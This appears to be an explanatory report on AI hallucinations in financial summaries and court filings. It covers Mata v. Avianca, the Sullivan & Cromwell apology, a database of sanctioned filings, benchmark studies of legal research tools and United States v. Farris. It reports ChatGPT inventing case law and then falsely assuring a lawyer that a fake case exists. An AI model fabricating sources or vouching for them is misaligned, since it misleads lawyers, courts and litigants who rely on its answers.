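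Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. The case is weak evidence about financial figures, because this was consulting work on a welfare system and the known errors were in references and a quotation. But it does show that the review processes of a large firm and its client can both miss sources that an outside specialist recognises as false. Gaetano (2026) reports in *False info, real problems* that even the largest accounting firms have still not brought hallucinations under control.

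Financial regulators mostly hold firms responsible. FINRA already suggests human review and regular checks for errors, and it wants brokerage firms to tighten their AI controls in 2027 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). India's securities regulator holds firms responsible for what their AI tools tell investors, Yadav and colleagues note. Under rules like these, a firm is as responsible for a misleading figure, such as the 4.6%, as for an invented one, such as the 5.9%. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has called on firms to manage the risks of AI models systematically, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

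### What recalculation can and cannot catch

Software can check financial figures by recomputing them, which isn't possible for most statements in a medical note. A firm can require the model to name the table cell behind each figure and to write calculations as formulas, which an ordinary program then runs. For Gap's reported operating margin, the formula would be 186 ÷ 4,039, and the program would return 4.6%. Bing's figure of 5.9% would have failed this test because no cell or formula yields it.

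This is a strong reply to the fear of invented numbers, and it removes most arithmetic slips as well. It works less well for errors in which the number is real:

| Error | Example | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Gap's operating margin was 5.9% | Yes |
| Wrong label | Gap's adjusted gross margin was 37.4% | Only if it also compares labels |
| Wrong period | The reported margin for the third quarter of 2022 was 3.9%, the figure for 2021 | Only if it also compares dates |
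| Wrong method | The fund paid 90% of $62.1 million | No |
| Silent choice of reading | "4.6%", when the user meant the full year | No |
| Omission | Earnings per share were $0.77, with no mention of a temporary tax benefit | No |

In Gap's release, about $0.31 of the $0.77 in earnings per share came from a tax benefit that Gap expected to reverse completely in the next quarter. A summary could therefore give the correct, traceable figure of $0.77 and still leave an investor with far too favorable an impression. Gap lost $0.75 per share in the next quarter.

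Clearer labels help with some of these errors. Yadav and colleagues renamed the vague fields in their records so that each name described its figure, for example "aum_change_cr" for the change in assets in crores, and tested this on three small models. Mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method from the one in the question. They fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when the figure was closely related to the one the user wanted, such as asset change instead of net inflow, and the models still tended to use the user's term for it.

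The researchers also had AI judges check answers against the data. The judges caught mislabelled figures only when given a description of what each field meant, and even then they passed answers that relied on another reading without saying so. Asking a model to compare the question with the data before answering reduced wrong answers, but mostly because the model then asked the user what she meant.

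## Invented cases in court filings, from Mata v. Avianca to 2026

A court citation should be even easier to check than a figure in a company's accounts, because it gives the volume and page where anyone can find the decision. But lawyers have filed citations to decisions that don't exist, and some kept defending them after the other side said it couldn't find the decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) traces how this happened in the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in federal court in Manhattan.

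### What the lawyer asked ChatGPT

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart hit his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss his claim as too late, because an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised for about 30 years and said he had worked only in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

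Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It replied that the answer depended on the country, then said that bankruptcy does pause the limit, but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law and followed up with requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

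Each of these prompts was worded as if helpful decisions existed, much as the doctor's question was worded as if serum neurostatin were a real test. Lawyers routinely write such prompts because their job is to find support for one side.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar and looked up none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. The invention then took almost three months to come out:

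- **1 March 2023:** LoDuca filed the document.
- **15 March:** Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven.
- **11 and 12 April:** Castel, whose own search had also failed, ordered LoDuca to supply copies of nine decisions.
- **25 April:** LoDuca filed text for eight of them, including six that ChatGPT had invented, and wrote that he could not locate the ninth.
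- **25 May:** Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT, three weeks after Castel had raised the possibility of sanctions.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", referring to one of the invented cases. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. In his first statement to the court, Schwartz suggested that he had asked before filing and that the answer had misled him. In his second, he said he had asked after Castel's order of 4 May and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

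No matter when Schwartz asked the model whether the case was real, its answer couldn't verify the citation, because a model without access to a legal database answers that question by the same process that produced the citation. Schwartz also searched for *Varghese* himself, which was a better test. When he couldn't find it, he concluded that it might be unpublished or hard to access.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake decision. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided facts they had reason to suspect and had made false statements, including LoDuca's lie that he needed more time because he was on vacation. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after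 Avianca's reply.

The fake cases wasted the airline's money and the court's time, and may have deprived Mata of arguments based on real decisions. When the lawyers' own defence counsel filed a brief about the sanctions, the first version listed three of the fake cases as authorities. Counsel caught and corrected the mistake.

### Why a citation is easy to fake

The full citation was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It refers to a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, at page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The citation combined mostly real parts that did not belong together.

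| Part | In the fake decision | What Castel found |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Varghese | No such party in that court since electronic filing began there in 2010 |
| Volume and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | Belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, from another court |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | Belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum, Higginbotham | All real, but Higginbotham sits on a different court |

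Legal writing contains so many citations in this form that a model learns it thoroughly. In a dispute about a flight, an airline's name is likely to follow "v." A page number follows "F.3d", and many numbers are plausible. As with birthdays, a model that hasn't learned the right number can only guess, and nothing in the citation's form shows whether the guess is wrong.

Two citations inside the fake *Varghese* decision look like distorted versions of real ones. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 U.S. 217, in 1996. ChatGPT cited it as 516 F.3d 1237, with a different court and a date 12 years later. It also changed *In re BDC 56 LLC* from 330 F.3d 111 to 330 B.R. 466. In both citations, the name and volume number are correct and the rest is wrong. This fits the evidence that models are most likely to invent when they have partly learned something.

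The longer texts were much less convincing. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline refused to let him board in Bangkok. Another fake decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. Castel thought that reading only the opening passages of *Varghese* would have exposed it. Current models write far more coherent prose, so readers can no longer rely on incoherence to reveal a fake decision.

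### An emergency motion from Sullivan & Cromwell

Schwartz said he didn't know ChatGPT could invent cases. The international law firm Sullivan & Cromwell could not give that explanation in April 2026, because it trained its lawyers on this risk.

On 9 April, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in it, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Andrew Dietderich, a senior bankruptcy partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of them a week after the filing. In a letter to the judge on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and apologised.

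The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules, which include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", before they can use generative AI. The office manual also requires them to check every citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow these rules. The firm's general citation review, which applies whether or not anyone has used AI, also missed the errors.

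The letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections fix a wrong page, date or quotation for a real decision. One changes the citation for *In re Soundview Elite* from volume 503 of the Bankruptcy Reporter to volume 543, and the year from 2014 to 2016. A reviewer who typed the name into a database would have found a real case and might have checked no further.

Sullivan & Cromwell attributed some of the errors wholly or partly to people. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the matter, it found more mistakes, mostly clerical, that it did not believe came from AI. Wrong page numbers evidently occur in ordinary legal drafting too, which may be one reason a reviewer doesn't treat them as a sign of a more serious problem.

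### What the database of cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. His total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 eleven months later, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

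Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. It excludes mere allegations, apart from some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but in one from April 2023, a Brazilian lawyer sent the country's electoral court a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT. Some entries record only a warning.

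Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 were American:

| Who relied on the material | US entries |
|---|---|
| People without a lawyer | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Others, such as expert witnesses and judges | About 20 |

Entries for lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. The United States has the most entries partly because its court records are easier to search.

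These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings are faulty, including those nobody caught, or how many filings people wrote with AI. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to lawyers, divides an earlier count of 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since the start of 2023. It gets one in 41,000, or about 0.002%, and warns that the true figure is almost certainly higher.

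The rate could be much higher. Suppose one case in 20, or two million cases, had a filing drafted with AI, and courts wrote about only one faulty filing in 20. There would then have been about 19,000 faulty filings, or nearly 1% of those drafted with AI. Both assumptions are invented, but they are no less reasonable than dividing by every case in the country.

The count has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The fall is more impressive because AI use is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students hired by firms for the summer, said they used AI at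 work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months. Faulty filings may also be getting harder to recognise. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeal court's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. Judges who see a real case misquoted may not suspect AI.

### Testing models on real decisions

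Testing models directly avoids the problem of uncaught errors. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels of US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeal courts and the district courts, where cases begin. They put 14 kinds of question about these cases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, in more than 800,000 queries.

The researchers could look up the right answers to nine kinds of question, such as who wrote the majority opinion. On these questions, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Admitting ignorance did not count against a model, but the models rarely did so.

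The other five kinds had no ready answer key. The researchers asked each question twice, with the temperature high enough for the replies to vary, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. This method misses any error that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

Some questions and courts were much harder than others:

- **Kind of question:** Models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to say yes to any case. That habit would explain the answer Schwartz got about *Varghese*. Asked for a case's central holding, the legal principle it stands for, they hallucinated at least 63% of the time.
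- **Relations between cases:** Asked whether two decisions agreed, they did little better than a coin toss.
- **Level of court:** Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for district courts.
- **Region:** Among appeal courts, models did well on those covering New York and California. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential.
- **Fame and age:** Within the Supreme Court, errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of cases and were most common for the oldest and newest.

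The researchers also asked questions based on false premises. They asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, and what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it never overruled. The models often supplied an answer. Llama 2 seemed to resist the false premises, but often only because it denied that a real case or judge existed.

Later articles have kept citing the 58% figure, though it describes a 2023 model working from memory on randomly chosen cases. Many of those cases were obscure, and lawyers seldom need to ask who wrote an obscure opinion. The pattern probably still holds better than the rates do, since models are still most likely to lack rare facts.

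### What newer models do

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested document drafting, which is closer to what got Schwartz into trouble. The researchers gave the same 92 requests for legal documents, based on filings that courts had criticised, to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users. They looked up all of the more than 8,000 resulting citations and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and page belonged to different cases.

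| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |

A brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 fakes on average at GPT-5.1's rate, compared with about 0.25 at the best GPT-4o rate. The increase is too large to be due to chance. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so there are more citations to check.

Liu and colleagues note that models increasingly cite lesser-known decisions instead of landmark ones. That can't fully explain the increase, because GPT-4o cited the least-known cases and had the lowest rate. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the recent fall in Charlotin's count suggests that its successors, or the search tools built around them, do better. The measure also doesn't count real cases cited for claims they don't support.

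Even the strongest models still make these subtler errors, which can occur in a brief that cites only real cases. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which models wrote briefs. Even the best models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that another court had set aside.

### People without a lawyer

Most people in Charlotin's database had no lawyer, and the pattern in Britain looks similar. Most of the dozens of British cases in 2026 came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to a November 2026 Guardian article quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The article also reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI response to an internet search.

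People without lawyers are more exposed to these errors at every step. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that they describe their problems in everyday words and may start from popular misconceptions about the law, which a model may accept and build on. The paper presents this as a plausible risk and does not measure it, but Dahl and colleagues' experiment with planted false premises supports it. Most people's disputes also begin in the lower courts, and the models in that experiment were least accurate about those courts' cases. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers have no subscription to a commercial legal database with which to check an answer, and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

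In June 2023, a week before Castel's order, a Maine court dismissed a complaint against the Federal National Mortgage Association by someone who had cited two fabricated cases, and ordered payment of the other side's legal fees and costs. It is unclear from the database entry whether the claim would have succeeded with real citations. Judges are often more lenient. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 such cases in New York's state courts within a year. Six involved people without lawyers, and the courts were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers.

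Bad legal advice can do more harm when it never reaches a court. ChatGPT first told Schwartz, before inventing any cases, that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit for suing. An injured passenger who got that answer at home might have waited and lost her claim. Because she would have filed nothing, no opposing lawyer would have checked the advice and no database would include her case.

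But many of these people have no prospect of hiring a lawyer, so without a chatbot they may get no advice at all. Liu and colleagues cite a bankruptcy court's view that people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI. Dahl and colleagues agree that the potential is large, but found the risks highest for the same group. None of these studies compares how people fare with a chatbot and with no help.

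### How courts have responded

American courts have mostly handled invented cases under rules they already had. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law supports it. That rule was enough for Judge Castel to conclude that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, took the same approach in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026. It ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less had she "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". Vaquill reports that the court had considered making every lawyer certify how they used AI but decided against it. The lawyer had named two legal research products among her sources, but the court did not determine which tool had produced the errors, and Rule 11 did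 not require it to.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, ethics guidance from 2024, requires managers to set clear policies on AI. The amount of checking it requires of a lawyer depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, since a tool that reformats dates needs less checking than one that finds precedents, but a hurried lawyer could decide that a trusted tool needs little. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell broke their firm's own rule, which was stricter than the opinion's standard.

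Penalties depend heavily on what lawyers do after someone notices an invented case. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases were cited to support. The judge called this a coverup, and the sums ordered came to $110,204. That is the largest amount Vaquill found for American lawyers; the median was $3,000. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, an appeal court, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and indicated that earlier candour might have reduced the penalty.

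It is doubtful that any of this deters people. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Several judges have written that milder sanctions did not work. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas is considering a rule under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Rule 11 and its state equivalents already cover most of this, so the Texas rule would mainly remind people of this duty when they sign.

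### Careless lawyers or a faulty tool

Many lawyers see these cases as ordinary carelessness with a new cause. Clio compares AI with a typist or a junior colleague, whose work a lawyer also has to check, and argues that lawyers need to follow existing rules. The facts of *Mata* support this view. Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and cited it anyway. Citations have also become easier to check. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs a free website where anyone can enter a citation and see whether the case exists, and its service for developers checks whole briefs against more than 18 million citations.

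A careless lawyer in 2015 might have cited too few cases or misread one, but would seldom have filed six that didn't exist, because inventing them took deliberate effort. Liu and colleagues found a made-up citation in a case from 2009, but describe such fabrications as rare before language models. Now a language model can invent the cases, and they end up in the filing if the lawyer doesn't remove them. The other side's lawyers and the judge then have to find the fakes, as they did in *Mata*.

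The old remedy of looking up each citation exposes invented cases but, as Hicks acknowledges, not real cases that fail to support the argument. To catch those, somebody has to read the decisions, which uses up much of the time that the AI saved.

Software can do only part of this reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84.4% of the errors overall but only about half of the wrong page references. The published scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A law firm could pay someone to sort through the warnings, but a tenant suing her landlord on her own would have to do it without the training to tell which ones matter.

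## Legal research tools that search real case law

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the companies that dominate American legal research, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers. Since late 2023, both companies have sold tools that use RAG to connect a language model to their databases of real decisions, which should make inventing cases unnecessary. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

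### The questions and the scoring

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Law that differs between courts or has recently changed | 70 | Whether private citizens in one group of states can sue under part of the Voting Rights Act |
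| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels was theft |
| Facts about a case | 30 | The year of a decision or the judge who wrote it |

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research both search court decisions and legislation. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it a search tool.

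An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a real source for something the source doesn't support. For example, the US Constitution does protect same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is a hallucination, because *Miranda* is about police questioning. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, as did refusals.

LexisNexis defines hallucination more narrowly, so a useless answer can still meet its promise of "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The citation met the company's definition because the link worked.

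| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 18% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages a model from declining to answer.

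Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low because it gave no complete answer to most questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 47% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

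The researchers suggest that Westlaw's rate is high partly because its answers are long, which gives them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly over its words, an answer of Westlaw's length would contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 0.26

or 26%. Length would then explain roughly half of the gap between 17% and 33%.

### How a search of real cases goes wrong

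A typical RAG system ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, but legal relevance also depends on which court decided a case, when, and how later courts treated it. Magesh and colleagues compared the tools' answers with the documents each had retrieved and identified several kinds of failure.

Legal research tools can retrieve sources that resemble the question but are irrelevant to it. In one test, Lexis+ AI had to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts while doing something immoral. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term that sounds similar. In another test, Ask Practical Law AI had to say whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. It retrieved guides to dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence, an issue a lawyer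 would have identified before starting to search.

Lexis+ AI stated that police may search a car for identity documents if the driver can't produce any. That rule came from a California case called *Arturo D.*, but the tool cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.*, as support. A court has to describe a rule to reject it, so the overruling decision can closely match a question about the old rule.

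Westlaw marks decisions that are no longer good law with a red flag. The researchers repeatedly saw its AI tool state a rule from such a decision without citing anything. They suspect that the system wrote the sentence first and then withheld the flagged citation. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law left readers with no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

Westlaw's tool has mistaken a party's statement and a lower court's ruling for the court's own decision. *Bragg v. Linden Research* concerned the online game Second Life. The decision mentions that Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognise players' intellectual property in what they created. The tool reported that the court had recognised these rights. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a trial court had refused to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a building. The appeal court reversed that ruling,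 but the tool presented the trial court's view as the outcome. Court decisions contain many passages that don't state the court's own view, because judges first set out each side's arguments and the ruling under appeal.

Legal research tools can fail to correct a false premise in a question. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes asking Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. The tool gave her views on international copyright as the reason. Ginsburg had joined the majority, and the case had nothing to do with copyright. This exchange came from a trial run and isn't counted in the results.

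In the main test, the tools did best on questions with false premises. When the researchers asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases. The chatbots that accepted invented blood tests did much worse, perhaps because a search for a rule that doesn't exist tends to find decisions stating the real one. The scoring also helped the tools, because on these questions only, a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

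The researchers estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because one answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply, including overruled cases | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

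Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, which a larger database would not fix.

### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main AI tool, and critics objected that the researchers had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. The researchers had asked for access three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company granted access after the study came out, and the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools tested.

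Thomson Reuters also disputed the result. In its reply, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it, and that the study included kinds of questions the tool rarely or never receives. LexisNexis told the website Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). But LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* presented the study as proof that its product was better than its competitors'.

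Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not a typical sample. They deliberately made the questions difficult, both to test the claim that RAG had solved hallucination and because lawyers most need research on unsettled points. Only the vendors know what customers normally ask. The range of 17% to 33% therefore refutes the advertising, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary answer is wrong. The rates were also high, though, for general research questions, which the tools are mainly meant to answer.

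Dahn's *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) reports that customers had asked the Westlaw tool more than 1.5 million questions. Even at the vendor's own figure of 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

Dahn's better argument is that most errors do little harm to a lawyer who reads the sources. A wrong reference in a correct answer is easy to spot, and a single wrong statement often contradicts the rest of the answer. He concedes that wholly wrong answers are more dangerous, because reading the cited sources doesn't always expose them. He adds that even at a 1% error rate, lawyers would need to check every answer.

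### Newer comparisons with lawyers and students

These results are more than two years old. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution. Other sources, including UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), still quote the old range as if it were current.

More recent evidence is more favourable to AI, but it mostly concerns other products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from law firms to three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the citations for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored between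 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the legal tools' average, but the legal tools scored an average of six points higher for their citations. A specialist database apparently helped more with finding good authority than with getting the law right.

The AI products beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, but the lawyers received fewer scores of zero. Some of the products' zeros may have been harmless, because technical faults left seven questions unanswered. On eight questions, ChatGPT and Midpage each reported that they could not find the right documents. ChatGPT often answered from memory anyway and could earn partial credit for it. Kalai and colleagues criticise this incentive to guess.

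Answers lost marks for being incomplete as well as for containing hallucinations, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers contained hallucinations. Marking down incomplete answers may have hurt the lawyers more than the AI, because the lawyers' answers were shorter. The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the main difficulties in the earlier study.

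The results don't show whether LexisNexis and Westlaw have improved, because all the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will make the industry look better than it is. An earlier Vals AI report, from February 2025, included Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel but tested tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

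In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, law students completed six realistic assignments with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses RAG, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments. The early version of the study had 127 students. The published version had 137, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now sells Vincent.

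AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students using Vincent AI, which searches real law, hallucinated at about the same rate as students without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. This is the best evidence that searching real law removes much of the hallucination risk that AI adds. However, the trial covered only students and products from 2024, and it can't isolate the effect of the search because the two tools also differed in other ways. It also measured finished work, so the result may partly reflect students' corrections of the tool's mistakes.

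### A criminal appeal drafted with CoCounsel

*United States v. Farris* shows what can happen when a lawyer doesn't correct these tools' errors. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky and was appealing against a sentence that had been lengthened because of his leading role in drug trafficking. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. Howe had a staff member upload the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the brief. He worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, then prepared a second brief in the same way.

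The first thing that made the judges suspicious was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes what they found when they read the briefs. Every authority they questioned was real, but three quotations appeared in none of the sources cited for them, and the briefs misrepresented two decisions:

| Decision | What the brief claimed | What the court had done |
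|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed a longer sentence for a leading role | It upheld the longer sentence |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court found no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone | The defendant had conceded that he did; the court ruled for him on how to count participants |

Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The judges wrote that citing real authorities did not excuse him, and they warned, citing Magesh and colleagues, that even tools from trusted legal companies can be inaccurate. They removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs over.

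The case shows that a tool with access to the real decisions can still produce a draft that reverses their meaning, but not how often CoCounsel makes such errors. The opinion doesn't include Howe's instructions to CoCounsel or the passages the tool retrieved, so it is unclear whether the search or the writing failed.

### Why a misread case is harder to catch

Howe filed his first brief in *Farris* on 21 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*, and the judges demanded an explanation four months later. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers reported after two weeks that they could not find the invented cases. Court schedules may explain some of the difference, but the errors in *Farris* were also harder to see.

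The citation for *Washington* leads to a real decision by the right court on the right subject, so looking it up would not have exposed the problem. Searching the decision for the quoted words would have shown that the quotation was invented. But if the brief had only paraphrased the case, the checker would have had no quotation to search for and would have had to read far enough to learn that the court upheld the sentence.

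Some errors can be missed even by someone who reads the relevant passage. *Lopez* describes the rule from *Arturo D.* and is good law, so a word search and a check for red flags could both miss the error. A reader has to notice that the court was describing the rule in order to reject it. In other cases, nothing in the cited decision is wrong, but a later or higher court has changed the law. Magesh and colleagues found many errors of this kind, which can be discovered only by reading something the tool didn't cite.

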